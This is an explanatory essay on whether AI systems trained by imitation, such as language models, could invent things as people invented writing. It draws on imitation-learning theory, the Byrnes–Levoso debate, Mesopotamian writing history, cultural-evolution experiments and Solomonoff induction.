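# Can an AI trained to imitate people invent as people do?

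## The question and the ideas it rests on

In imitation learning, engineers train an AI system to predict what a demonstrator will do next, then let the system act on its predictions. The demonstrator may be a person or another computer program. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, start out this way. Their developers train them to predict enormous quantities of human-written text, one small piece at a time, and then use the predictions to produce new text.

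People invented writing without any examples of it to copy. Inventing things is part of how people behave, so an AI that imitated people faithfully enough should be able to invent things like writing too. But such an AI learns only from what people have already done, and it is hard to see how it could produce something that appears nowhere in that record. Researchers disagree about which of these two arguments is wrong.

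### How predicting text becomes imitating people

In the technical sense, a language model is a system that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, take the phrase "So long and thanks for" as their example. Their imaginary model gives the next word "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, and choose among far more than four.)

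The model is a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic steps. What it computes depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. The weights usually start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training improves the predictions by reducing a penalty called log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the next word was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it was "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the average loss.

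Average log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the proportions in which people choose each word. Suppose that people who have written "So long and thanks for" continue with those four words in exactly those proportions. A model that matches the proportions has an average loss of 1.21. A model that puts 0.25 on each word averages 1.39, and one that puts 0.91 on "all", the most common choice, and 0.03 on each of the others averages about 2.0. Log loss therefore pushes the model toward the demonstrators' unusual choices as well as their common ones, which matters for invention because people rarely invent.

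This kind of training produces more than a lookup table of phrases. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes work by Tyler Chang and co-authors, who compared small networks at successive points in training with crude models that only count how often short strings of words occur. Early on, the networks' predictions resembled plain word frequencies, then counts of word pairs, then of triples, and eventually of strings of five. Later, the networks matched the counting models less closely because they had begun to generalise and could make sensible predictions for strings they had never seen. Everyone in this debate accepts that trained networks generalise, but they disagree about how far.

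A program makes the predictor write by picking the next word at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, feeding the longer text back in and repeating. This turns prediction into imitation. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of future AI systems that would learn the way brains do, finds this very odd. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he points out that an observation, "the next letter here was *a*", turns directly into a behaviour, putting out an *a* in the same situation. People can't convert observations into behaviour this directly, because listeners predict sounds but speaking requires commands to the muscles of the mouth and throat, and no simple rule translates one into the other. Byrnes says people imitate each other because they want to, and are less likely to take up skateboarding if someone they despise has just started.

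During training, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, a language model always predicts from the correct text so far, even where its own earlier prediction was wrong. When it writes, it predicts from its own earlier output, including its mistakes. Small errors can then lead it into situations unlike its training examples, where it makes larger errors. Self-driving cars that learn from human drivers can slowly drift off the road for the same reason.

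How bad is this? Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-word prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, the most basic form of imitation learning. They start from a reassuring theorem by Foster and colleagues. If at least one of the models that training could produce matches the demonstrator exactly, then

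$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $D_H^2$, the squared Hellinger distance, measures how much the model's distribution over whole texts differs from the demonstrator's, from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). The number of training texts is $n$, the number of candidate models is $|\Pi|$, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the text, so with enough data errors need not accumulate as the text gets longer.

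Real networks probably don't meet the condition, since a limited network has to represent something as complicated as all the text on the internet. For this case, Rohatgi and colleagues construct examples in which some available model lies within a small distance $\varepsilon^2$ of the demonstrator, but ordinary training picks one whose distance grows like $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the number of tokens. If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001, the distance is on the order of 0.1 for a text of 1,000 tokens, and at 10,000 tokens the output may bear little relation to what the demonstrator would have written. These worst cases show that training a model to imitate doesn't guarantee that it will, though actual language models often do much better.

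The reassuring theorem covers only texts that start the way the training texts start and continue as the demonstrator would, so it puts no bound on what the model does in situations the demonstrator never reached.

### Two ways to learn, and one way to go beyond demonstration

Once training ends, developers normally freeze the weights. A model can still learn from its context window, the text it can read while producing its next output, which may run to hundreds of thousands of words. Users often get better answers when they put a few worked examples of a new task into the prompt, even though no weights change. This is called in-context learning, and it can be shallower than it looks. Jurafsky and Martin note that examples with wrong answers sometimes help too, apparently because the examples mostly show what sort of task it is and what an answer should look like.

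A language model keeps what it learned in training in its weights, but what it reads afterwards stays only in its context window and is lost when the window is cleared. A person who studies a subject for a year has nothing quite like this division, and much of the later argument depends on it.

Predicting human text is also only the first stage of training, called pretraining. It produces a base model, which continues any text it is given. Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, which still means predicting text that someone supplied. After that they adjust it toward answers that people prefer, and finally they apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. For a language model, the reward often comes from problems with checkable answers. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of counting the slices in two large pizzas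 of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8 each, which makes 48. The model tries the problem, a program checks the final number, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

In imitation learning, an output is good if the demonstrator would have produced it. Reinforcement learning instead uses a score, and an output can score well even if no person has ever taken the steps that led to it.

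### Byrnes and Levoso

An exchange in February 2026 did much to shape the current form of the dispute. Byrnes had published *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). The post is an imaginary conversation with an optimist in which Byrnes mainly argues that ASI would be dangerous by default. One step of the argument concerns imitation.

Byrnes asks how any AI system can do impressive things, given that random actions almost never achieve anything. He sees only two ways that work in practice: the system can have goals about the future and search for actions that achieve them, which he calls consequentialism, or it can copy what skilled people would do. He thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities by copying, and concludes that while that remains true, they will never work things out "way beyond the human-created training data".

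The imaginary optimist reasonably replies that people don't go far beyond their own training data either. Most of the time they do things that others have done before, and even a leading expert adds only one small step. Byrnes grants this about individuals but answers that humanity as a whole has gone enormously far. People have the same kind of brain that they had in Africa in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. Since then they have developed science, technology and industry without any outside data. He credits this to the consequentialist machinery in human brains.

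In the comments on the post, Victor Levoso objected that this proves less than it seems to. If people can invent things like writing, then a system that cannot invent at a human level is a poor imitation of people. Byrnes seemed to be assuming that imitation copies people's outward behaviour without the abilities behind it, which his opponents would not accept. Levoso also thought that the phrase about going far past human data mixed two questions: whether AI systems will come to think in ways very different from people, and whether they can invent anything new or can only reuse the reasoning in their data. A perfect imitator of people might think exactly as people do and still, given time, invent writing.

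That distinction seems right, and it somewhat weakens the original claim. The history of human invention shows that a process can go very far beyond its starting data, but not that the process must be alien to the people whose behaviour supplied the data, since those people did the inventing themselves.

Byrnes replied that language models clearly draw on deep and wide understanding when they answer a question. His narrower claim was that people, alone and together, keep learning for years and centuries, building each new idea on earlier ones, and that language models do nothing equivalent. Such learning is usually called continual learning. He imagined a great many models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, and predicted that they would not produce a new civilisation's worth of science. A month later he devoted a post to the narrower claim, *You can't imitation-learn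 how to continual-learn*.

Levoso was only partly satisfied, and argued that if people in the box would make progress and language models would not, the models are failing to imitate people, so Byrnes was presenting a defect of present models as a defect of imitation learning. Levoso thought the interesting question was whether a system could learn by imitation whatever process people use when they invent. Levoso was partly playing devil's advocate, and personally expected that a language model with reinforcement learning, and perhaps some change to its memory, could probably do what Byrnes thought impossible.

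### Three different claims

Much of the disagreement comes from moving between claims about different things.

One claim is about an ideal case, a perfect imitator whose probabilities for the next action equal the demonstrator's after every possible history, including histories that never occurred in the data. Levoso's objection is strongest here because it is nearly true by definition. If people in some situation would eventually invent writing, a perfect imitator of them would too. No experiment on an existing model could refute this. But no finite amount of data guarantees a perfect imitator, as the limit on Foster and colleagues' theorem suggests.

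A claim about a trained network differs from a claim about an ideal imitator. A trained network has a fixed size, was trained on a finite amount of text and normally keeps the same weights after training. Whether it invents depends on how it generalises to situations its data did not cover, and the definition of imitation cannot settle that. Byrnes's narrower claim is about trained networks, so it could be true even if everything Levoso says about the ideal imitator is also true. The two of them spent part of their exchange working this out.

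The AI systems people use have also been through reinforcement learning, and may search through many candidate answers. Byrnes limits the term "imitative learning" to pretraining, but argues that pretraining accounts for nearly all of the ability of even these systems. In *Foom & Doom 2* he illustrates this with numbers that he admits are partly made up. A network with random weights might produce a correct proof of some hard theorem with probability $10^{-50}$. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1%, training on people's preferences to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the total improvement.

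The conclusion drawn from that example depends heavily on the choice of scale. For anyone who needs the proof, going from one success in a thousand attempts to nearly one in three turns a curiosity into a useful tool. Levoso raised a related worry that older evidence about where the abilities come from may not hold for long, because reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. Byrnes had allowed in 2025 that his rule of thumb might fail if reinforcement learning grew enough.

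Evidence about one kind of system does not necessarily apply to another. If a base model fails to invent something, the same model might still succeed after reinforcement learning. If a system finds a new proof after long practice against an automatic checker, that is good evidence of what imitation and such practice can do together, but much weaker evidence of what imitation can do alone.

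## How people invented writing

The argument that a good enough imitator of people could invent things relies on the historical claim that people invented writing with no examples to copy. How impressive that was depends on what the inventors already had. The best evidence comes from Mesopotamia, a region mostly in modern Iraq, because people there wrote on durable clay.

Scholars usually use "writing" to mean marks from which a reader can recover particular words. Wordless diagrams for assembling furniture convey complicated instructions, but they aren't writing in this sense, because two readers could put the instructions into quite different words. The first Mesopotamian tablets were more like those diagrams than like a modern page.

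### From clay counters to signs for sounds

In *Tokens and Writing* (2013), the archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat gives the best-known account of what came before the tablets. It begins about 7500 BC, when people in farming villages from Syria to Iran started making small clay cones, spheres, cylinders and other shapes, which she calls tokens. In her view, each shape stood for a unit of one kind of goods. A cone was a small measure of grain, a sphere a larger one, and an egg-shaped token a jar of oil. There was no token for the number three, so people recorded three jars of oil with three egg-shaped tokens. By about 3500 BC, the number of shapes had grown from about 12 to some 350, as city workshops began making textiles, jewellery, bread and beer.

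About 3300 BC, temple officials started sealing the tokens for an unpaid debt inside a hollow clay ball, which archaeologists call an envelope. The closed ball would hide the tokens, so officials first pressed them into its wet surface. The marks on the outside recorded the same information as the tokens inside. Within about a century, officials had stopped filling envelopes and were pressing the marks into solid clay tablets.

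About 3100 BC, scribes began to draw the more complicated shapes with a pointed stylus. They also stopped repeating a sign for every item. The marks for small and large measures of grain came to mean 1 and 10, so scribes could record 33 jars of oil with three round marks, three wedges and one sign for oil. About 3000 BC, administrators wanted the names of the people who gave or received goods. Names are hard to draw, so scribes drew things whose words sounded like what they wanted to write. In Sumerian, the language of southern Mesopotamia, the words for "arrow" and "life" sounded the same. *From Accounting to Writing* explains that a scribe could write the name "An is my life" as a star, for the sky god An, followed by an arrow. Readers supplied the "is". This method, called the rebus principle, connected signs to the sounds of speech.

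If this account is right, writing developed in small steps, each dealing with a problem that some official had at the time, so nobody had to come up with the idea of writing.

Parts of this account are probably wrong, however. Zimansky (1993) reviewed *Before Writing*, the two-volume work in which Schmandt-Besserat published her evidence, and entered its catalogue of about 7,400 tokens into a database. One of her most persuasive examples is a disk marked with a cross, which looks just like the later sign for sheep. The catalogue contains only 15 of these, although later Mesopotamian clerks recorded livestock constantly. It contains 60 of the tokens that she reads as nails and 136 of a type that she connects with work. Of the 50 types of elaborate token that she links to written signs, 18 are known from only one example. Zimansky thought that these figures came close to disproving the link.

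Evidence also counts against the idea that a single token system lasted for thousands of years. In *Reconsidering 'Tokens'*, Bennison-Chapman (2018) studied almost 3,000 of the early clay objects individually and found that people used them for several purposes, even within one village. Those purposes probably included counting, but she found no evidence of a shared code. This weakens Schmandt-Besserat's further suggestion that thousands of years of practice with tokens prepared the human mind for writing by training it in abstraction.

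The evidence for the later part of the sequence is stronger. Few specialists doubt that the numerals on the tablets are related to the marks on the envelopes. A clay ball from the city of Nuzi, made about two thousand years later, shows how such an envelope could work. Its inscription mentions 49 sheep, and it held 49 pebbles. A written tablet recorded the same transaction, so the pebbles were perhaps for a shepherd who couldn't read.

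Some of the picture signs more likely came from the designs on seals, the carved stones that officials rolled across wet clay to mark goods and documents. Kelley, Cartolano and Ferrara (2024), in *Seals and signs*, compared the earliest signs with seal designs from about 4400 to 3400 BC and found a few convincing matches. The best are a fringed cloth and a vessel in a net. Both appear on seals that officials rolled over envelopes and number tablets before writing existed, and later became signs in accounts of textiles and vessels. Scribes took other signs from objects around them. A crude bowl, probably the kind workers received their food in, became the sign for a ration, and a head next to the bowl meant "disburse" or "eat".

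But most of the signs have no known ancestor. The earliest script, proto-cuneiform, appears around 3200 BC in Uruk, a city of perhaps 20,000 to 50,000 people, and has 800 or 900 signs. Many specialists conclude that one person or a small group put the system together fairly suddenly. This is the best candidate for a real leap in the invention of writing, but it may have been smaller than it looks. Just before proto-cuneiform appeared, clerks were already adding one or two signs for common goods, such as oil or textiles, to tablets that otherwise held only numbers. Extending that practice to hundreds of goods, officials and institutions took a lot of work and some organising ability, but the basic idea of putting a picture next to a number was already in use. The dating is also poor, because nearly all the Uruk tablets come from rubbish that builders used to level foundations, so a development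 that took two or three generations could easily look instantaneous.

Writing came to represent speech only slowly. About nine in ten of the roughly 6,000 surviving proto-cuneiform tablets are accounts. They leave out most of the grammar, and their signs don't follow the order of spoken words. Scholars have found perhaps fifteen cases in which a sign stands for a sound, such as the sign for a reed, *gi*, which was also used for the verb *gi*, "to return". Such spellings became important only after 3000 BC, largely because scribes needed to write foreign words and adapt the script to Akkadian, an unrelated language. Signs began to follow the order of speech after 2500 BC. Religious texts, histories and letters appear from about 2500 BC, at least seven hundred years after the first tablets.

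Writing at Uruk doesn't seem to have begun the way the Sumerians themselves described. In one of their poems, Enmerkar, a king of Uruk, has a message too long for his messenger to remember, so he becomes the first person to put words on clay. Byrnes describes invention as a search for actions that will achieve a goal. This fits the clerks well enough, but their goal was to keep track of barley, and people only later used their invention to record speech.

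### How rare was it?

Scholars generally count four places where people invented writing independently: Mesopotamia, Egypt, China and Mesoamerica (southern Mexico and the Maya region). Every other known script either descends from one of these or was influenced by one. The number is uncertain. The Indus Valley script of the third millennium BC might be a fifth, but nobody has deciphered it or shown that it was writing.

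Of the four, Egypt is the disputed case. In the 1950s the usual view was that writing began once, in Mesopotamia, and that the idea then spread to Egypt and eventually to China. Later finds at Abydos in Upper Egypt undermined this view. Excavators there found about two hundred small bone and ivory tags and more than a hundred jars, inscribed with what may be the names of people, places and institutions. These appear to be about as old as the first Uruk tablets, and early Egyptian writing seems to have relied more on signs for sounds than early Mesopotamian writing did. But the two regions were in contact (the fringed cloth shown on Mesopotamian seals also appears on a seal from Saqqara in Egypt), so it's hard to rule out that some Egyptian had heard of marks on clay.

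China and Mesoamerica are better evidence of independent invention, because they were far from the other early writing systems, but they reveal less about the steps. The earliest surviving Chinese writing, from about 1200 BC, records questions that the Shang kings' diviners put to the gods, on turtle shells and the shoulder blades of oxen. It is already a working system, and if the earlier stages were accounts on bamboo or wood, they have rotted away. Mesoamerican writing, which was in use by the middle of the first millennium BC, is mostly about rulers, gods and the calendar. Bookkeeping therefore may not have been the only route to writing, though it is hard to be sure because perishable records have been lost.

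Despite these differences, all four systems combined signs for words with signs for sounds, which their inventors derived through the rebus principle. None was an alphabet. The inventors apparently took the steps that were easiest from their starting points, since speakers readily notice words and syllables but usually have to learn to hear the single consonants and vowels in a word.

Independent inventions of writing were rare, with roughly one at most per billion births in the fourth millennium BC. This assumes that about 50 million people were alive at any time (estimates vary a great deal) and that births each year came to 4% of the population. About two billion people were then born in that millennium, and they invented writing independently at most twice. No earlier invention of writing is known, although people had had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years. A complete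 record of human behaviour up to 4000 BC would contain no example of writing for an imitator to learn from.

Most of those two billion people had no accounts to keep, so the figure is a poor guide to how hard the problem was for a clerk in Uruk. But even large and complicated states didn't always invent writing. The Incas and several West African kingdoms governed without it.

### People who knew only that writing existed

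Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith born around 1770, could not read any language. He had seen white settlers use marks on paper to record words, and in the late 1810s he began making signs for Cherokee. He first tried a sign for each word, then switched to a sign for each syllable, which required far fewer. By 1821 he had a complete system of 86 signs, later reduced to 85. Many of them look like Latin or Greek letters but stand for unrelated sounds. The Cherokee Nation officially adopted the script in 1825.

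In Liberia in the 1830s, Momolu Duwalu Bukele introduced a script for the Vai language in which each sign stands for a syllable, as in Sequoyah's Cherokee script. He said it had come to him in a dream. He had earlier lived on the coast, where he would have met people who could read, and some historians think he had also heard of the Cherokee script, since migrants of part-Cherokee descent had settled there. Others credit the script to a Vai secret society, the Poro. If Bukele did know of the Cherokee script, he had much more to work from than Sequoyah did.

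Sequoyah went from word signs to a full set of sound signs within a few years. Mesopotamian scribes took many centuries to bring their script close to speech, and word signs never disappeared from any of the four original systems. Knowing that writing was possible, and what it was for, must have saved Sequoyah much of that time. He also had no profession of scribes to satisfy. In Mesopotamia, trainee scribes copied a list of about 140 official titles almost unchanged for nearly a thousand years, including titles that nobody held any more.

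A language model is trained entirely on writing, so its position is much more like Sequoyah's than the first clerks'.

### Copying and guessing

There are two rival accounts of how people come up with inventions like writing. The first gives most of the credit to copying. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study how cultures change, describe a society as a "collective brain", in which new ideas come from many people learning from one another and seldom from one exceptional mind. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* sets out the reasoning. Even the cleverest person understands only a small part of how the surrounding world works, and usually overestimates how much they understand. Partial understanding can produce small improvements, but larger advances mostly come from lucky accidents and from combining existing ideas. Both are more common where people have many contacts,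 copy accurately and know different things. Uruk was a good place for both because it was nearly twice the size of the next largest settlement and traded from Iran to Turkey.

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested part of this account in 2019 with students in Lille. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding four weights along its spokes. The students worked in chains of five, and each saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to turn, but an uneven arrangement can give it a push at the start. The wheels got faster along the chains, but later students were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In a second version, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. The theories didn't help, and they seem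 to have narrowed the range of arrangements that later students tried.

A later review, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, takes experiments like this one to show that a technology can improve without anyone knowing why, as long as people copy the solutions that work. But *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* points out that a second study in the same framework found that understanding did help. According to *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, the students also knew some basic physics from school and could form ideas about the wheel, so their attempts weren't blind. They were also given an exact speed after every attempt, which is more precise feedback than a clerk got from trying out a new sign.

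The physicist David Deutsch defends nearly the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can see one another's behaviour but not the ideas behind it, and that any piece of behaviour is consistent with endlessly many ideas. A child watching an adult has to work out which movements matter and what they are for by guessing, checking the guess against what the adult does next, and guessing again. People arrive at new ideas in the same way, so on Deutsch's view copying an idea already takes creativity. He thinks creativity evolved because it let our ancestors pick up existing customs accurately. That would explain why people had the ability to innovate for so long while innovating so little.

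Some experiments with simpler technologies support the same conclusion. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people who had never made a basket made one and then improved it, apparently by reasoning about cause and effect. The study also suggests that someone who finds a discarded tool can often work out how to make it by inferring its purpose and what its maker intended. This is much harder when they cannot tell from the object why it works. Understanding matters most when circumstances change. Henrich has described people who prepare manioc, a root that can be poisonous, by a long procedure that works, though they cannot explain its steps. But *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that if the usual materials ran out, they would often need to know what each step was for in order to adapt the procedure.

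Much of the disagreement arises because the two accounts answer different questions. Selective copying explains how a society builds up techniques that no member could have devised alone, while Deutsch explains how one person grasps someone else's idea. We need both to explain the history of writing. Trainees could copy a list of obsolete titles without understanding it, and this copying kept the script alive. But the first person to read an arrow as "life" had to guess what the writer was trying to do, which cannot have been much easier than coming up with the idea.

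Researchers still disagree about whether the new variants were mostly accidents or mostly intelligent guesses. Clay tablets can't settle the question, because an accident and a guess leave the same mark. Sequoyah's change from signs for words to signs for syllables looks much more like a guess. It would be surprising if none of the clerks at Uruk ever made a guess of that kind, even if most of their work was routine.

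On either account, an inventor of writing had to do less than we might assume from the finished system. Each step stayed close to existing practice: pressing a token into clay, drawing a familiar emblem beside a number, or using the sign for a reed to write a word that sounded like it. People also had to preserve these steps. Suppose that writing takes five steps, and that a city has a one in ten chance of finding the next one in any generation. If people keep each step they find, all five take an average of 50 generations, or about 1,250 years. If they keep nothing and must find all five in the same generation, the average wait is 100,000 generations, or about 2.5 million years. These numbers are made up, but similar ones also give a very large gap. People preserved the steps in large part by storing tablets in archives and making students copy them in schools.

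Someone also had to judge which steps were worth keeping. The test for an account was presumably whether another official could use the tablet without its writer present. People had to try the new signs on real business and drop the ones that caused confusion, but they didn't have to understand why a sign worked or foresee that its descendants would record poems. A system trained only to predict may or may not have this kind of feedback from use.

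## What a perfect imitator of people would do

If the clerks of Uruk could take these steps, a good enough imitation of the clerks could too. Levoso's objection to Byrnes depends on this idea, and some notation helps show what the idea requires.

Think of a person's life as a series of steps. At step $t$ the person perceives something, $o_t$, and then does something, $a_t$. Call everything before that step the history, $h_t$. The person takes action $a_t$ with some probability $P(a_t \mid h_t, o_t)$, and a perfect imitator takes it with probability $Q(a_t \mid h_t, o_t)$, where

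$$Q(a_t \mid h_t, o_t) = P(a_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$

for every action and every possible history. That includes new situations, such as being the first clerk who needed to record a foreigner's name.

The argument has three premises. People in some circumstances invent writing with a probability above zero, as the Mesopotamian tablets prove. The imitator matches people's probabilities after every history. And the world treats the imitator as it would treat a person, so that clay takes its marks and other officials try to read them. The probability of a whole course of events is then

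$$\prod_t \Pr(o_t \mid h_t)\,P(a_t \mid h_t, o_t).$$

Replacing $P$ with $Q$ changes none of the factors, so it doesn't change the product. This is true for every course of events, including those that end with a writing system, so a population of perfect imitators, left in the same world for long enough, would invent writing as often as people do.

A perfect imitator would also invent writing no more often than people do. In the fourth millennium BC, people invented it at most about once per billion births. The rate was much higher in Uruk, where about a million people were born in the 500 years before 3000 BC, if the city had 50,000 people and annual births were 4% of the population. Even so, a thousand perfect imitations of Uruk's clerks, run for thirty years, would probably keep barley accounts without inventing writing. So an existing model's failure to invent anything in a short test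 is only weak evidence that it imitates people badly.

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AI agents, made a similar argument in reply to Byrnes in the comments on *Alignment proposal*, a post by Wyeth and Abram Demski. Wyeth wrote that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person should also learn. Byrnes had imagined a world where no animal had ever used language. Imitation learning would be hopeless there, Byrnes argued, because there would be nothing to imitate, but some other learning method could still invent language and science, because our own ancestors did. That seems right, but it's compatible with the argument above. Imitation needs someone to imitate, but it doesn't follow that an imitator of those ancestors would have failed to invent language and science.

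The argument is strongest for a population whose members are born, learn from one another and die. It is much weaker for one imitated person who works alone for a thousand years, because nobody has lived that long and there may be no fact about what such a person would do.

### An imitator that nobody can build

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes considers whether a system that watches another program learn could go on improving as that program would have. He accepts that "Solomonoff induction on an imaginary hypercomputer" could, but doubts that the networks people can actually train could.

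Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Solomonoff induction* describes it as taking every computable method of predicting the future from the past, giving simpler methods more weight, and adjusting the weights as data come in. These methods include an exact copy of you trying to predict the next digit in a string of 1s and 0s, though the copy starts with very little weight.

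The mathematics is simpler than one might expect. As Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets it out, each candidate $i$ gives a probability $\mu_i(x)$ to any sequence of data $x$, and the combined predictor uses the weighted sum

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x).$$

A candidate that has predicted the data well makes up a larger share of this sum, and so has more influence on the next prediction. Since the sum includes the term $w_i\mu_i(x)$ and no term is negative, $\xi(x)$ is at least $w_i\mu_i(x)$. Taking logarithms gives a limit on how much worse the mixture can do than any one candidate:

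$$\text{loss of the mixture} - \text{loss of candidate } i \;\le\; -\log w_i.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. In the usual version, a candidate that takes $K$ bits to write down as a program starts with a weight of about $2^{-K}$, so the mixture's total extra loss is at most about $K$ bits. Because this total is bounded, the mixture's predictions converge on the demonstrator's true probabilities if some program behaves exactly as the demonstrator does.

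Even an ideal imitator has to learn whom it is imitating, and that could still take a very long time. Suppose the program for a particular person takes a trillion bits (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one). Someone who speaks and writes 20,000 words a day for 70 years produces about 500 million words. The limit would then allow about 2,000 bits of extra loss on every word, which is too loose to guarantee anything useful. In practice the mixture should do far better, because much shorter programs would predict the person fairly well and records of other people would help.

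Nobody could build this imitator, even with unlimited time. Sterkenburg summarizes an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computer program could eventually learn to predict every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. Then someone could write a second program that runs the first at each step and outputs a digit to which the first assigned no higher probability than the other. The second program's output is computable, but the first never learns to predict it, which contradicts the assumption. Solomonoff's approach avoids the contradiction by giving up full computability. A computer can approach the ideal probabilities from below, but it can't determine how close it has come.

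This matters less for imitation, because an imitator of people doesn't have to predict every computable sequence. It only needs a set of candidates that includes something very close to people. Byrnes thinks the real difference between Solomonoff induction and a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is in their candidates. Solomonoff's candidates are all the computable algorithms, so the mixture converges on the demonstrator. A transformer's candidates are only what it can compute with some setting of its weights, so training can at best find the one closest to the demonstrator. Byrnes thinks that a person who learns for years is far outside that set. Whether this is true depends mostly on whether a network with fixed weights can copy a learning process, which is a separate question from whether perfect imitators would invent.

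An imitator also has to act, which creates a problem that a pure predictor doesn't have. Suppose a clerk counts 33 jars in a storeroom and writes 33 on a tablet. An imitator that has seen only tablets doesn't know how many jars there are, but it can choose each number as often as a clerk would. If it then treats its own "33" as it would treat a real clerk's, it will conclude that the storeroom holds 33 jars. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, deals with this by adding a rule to Solomonoff's method that the imitator doesn't count its own actions as evidence and changes its beliefs only in response to what the world does next. For example, it can learn from an official's complaint that two jars are missing. Ortega shows that with this rule, the total divergence between the imitator's actions and the demonstrator's stays finite.

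The storeroom example also shows that "imitating people" is ambiguous. People act on things they have seen, remembered and thought about, and most of these are never written down. A perfect imitator of a clerk would therefore be a different system from a perfect imitator of the clerk's tablets, and language models are trained to be something like the second.

### Copying the record and copying the process

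A language model also learns from a finite collection of text. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), training a model to predict the next token is mathematically equivalent to training it to match the distribution of that text. A model that matched it perfectly would be useless for invention.

Suppose the data consist of 1,000 different tablets. The model with the lowest possible loss on them gives each tablet a probability of 1/1,000 and every other text a probability of zero. Its average loss is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats per tablet (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). When this model writes, it can only reproduce one of the 1,000 tablets, although the clerks who wrote them wrote new ones every working day. Its loss on any other tablet is infinite.

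A model can match the record without matching the process that produced it, but the argument's perfect imitator must match the process. Any finite record is consistent with infinitely many processes. The learner chooses between them through its inductive bias, which is its preference for one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. Sterkenburg notes that every practical learning method has such a bias, and that a bias that helps in some circumstances will hurt in others.

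Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli studied this in 2024 in diffusion models, which generate pictures, and could work out most of the answer with a formula. Engineers train these models by adding random noise to real pictures and having the network estimate how to remove it. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. For a finite set of training pictures, an exact formula gives the best possible noise remover, and a model that used it would always reproduce one of the training pictures. But trained models produce pictures that nobody has seen before.

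Kamb and Ganguli traced the difference to two limits of convolutional networks, a common design for handling images. When such a network cleans up one part of a picture, it relies mainly on the area nearby. It also treats the same pattern much the same wherever it appears. Each small area therefore resembles a patch of a training picture, but neighbouring areas can draw on different pictures, and a patch from a top left corner can turn up in the middle. The result is a mosaic that looks plausible up close everywhere. The number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the number of patches.

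They then wrote a formula for a machine with only these two limits and compared its pictures with those of trained networks that started from the same noise. On standard collections of small pictures, the formula typically accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the networks' pictures. It also explains some well-known mistakes. A network that uses only nearby parts of a picture can't count limbs, so it may give a figure three arms.

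These models produce new pictures because they can't reach the best possible score on their training data. A system trained to match a record can therefore do more than repeat it. But the novelty is modest, since every patch comes from a training picture and the network can't distinguish a good new combination from a figure with three arms. The result also doesn't carry over directly to language models, which rely on attention, a mechanism that lets every part of the input affect every other. Kamb and Ganguli's formula fitted image networks with attention noticeably less well than those without it.

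### What a very small loss can hide

Developers test language models on text kept out of the training data. A model that merely repeated its training text would do badly on such a test, so a model that does well must have learned something about the process that produced the text. But the test barely measures how well a model handles rare events, such as invention.

Suppose that one document in a million contains a truly inventive step. Call this probability $p = 10^{-6}$. Suppose a model is otherwise perfect but gives such steps a probability of only $q = 10^{-12}$. Its expected extra loss per document is

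$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \approx p\left(\ln\frac{p}{q} - 1\right) \approx 0.000013 \text{ nats}.$$

For comparison, a 1,000-token document with an average loss of 2 nats per token has a total loss of 2,000 nats. The model's near-total inability to invent adds less than one part in a hundred million to that. Even if the model were much worse at inventing, the loss would barely rise, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the error. If $q$ were $10^{-100}$, the extra loss would still be only about 0.0002 nats.

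Out of a billion documents, people would write about a thousand that contain an inventive step, while the model would most likely write none.

These probabilities are invented, so the calculation doesn't show that real models have this defect, only that a low loss is no evidence against it. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised the general worry that most of the abilities people care about may affect only the last tiny part of the loss, which is so small that developers would need vastly larger test sets to distinguish it from chance. Developers could then forecast the loss of future models very accurately and still have no idea when those abilities would arrive.

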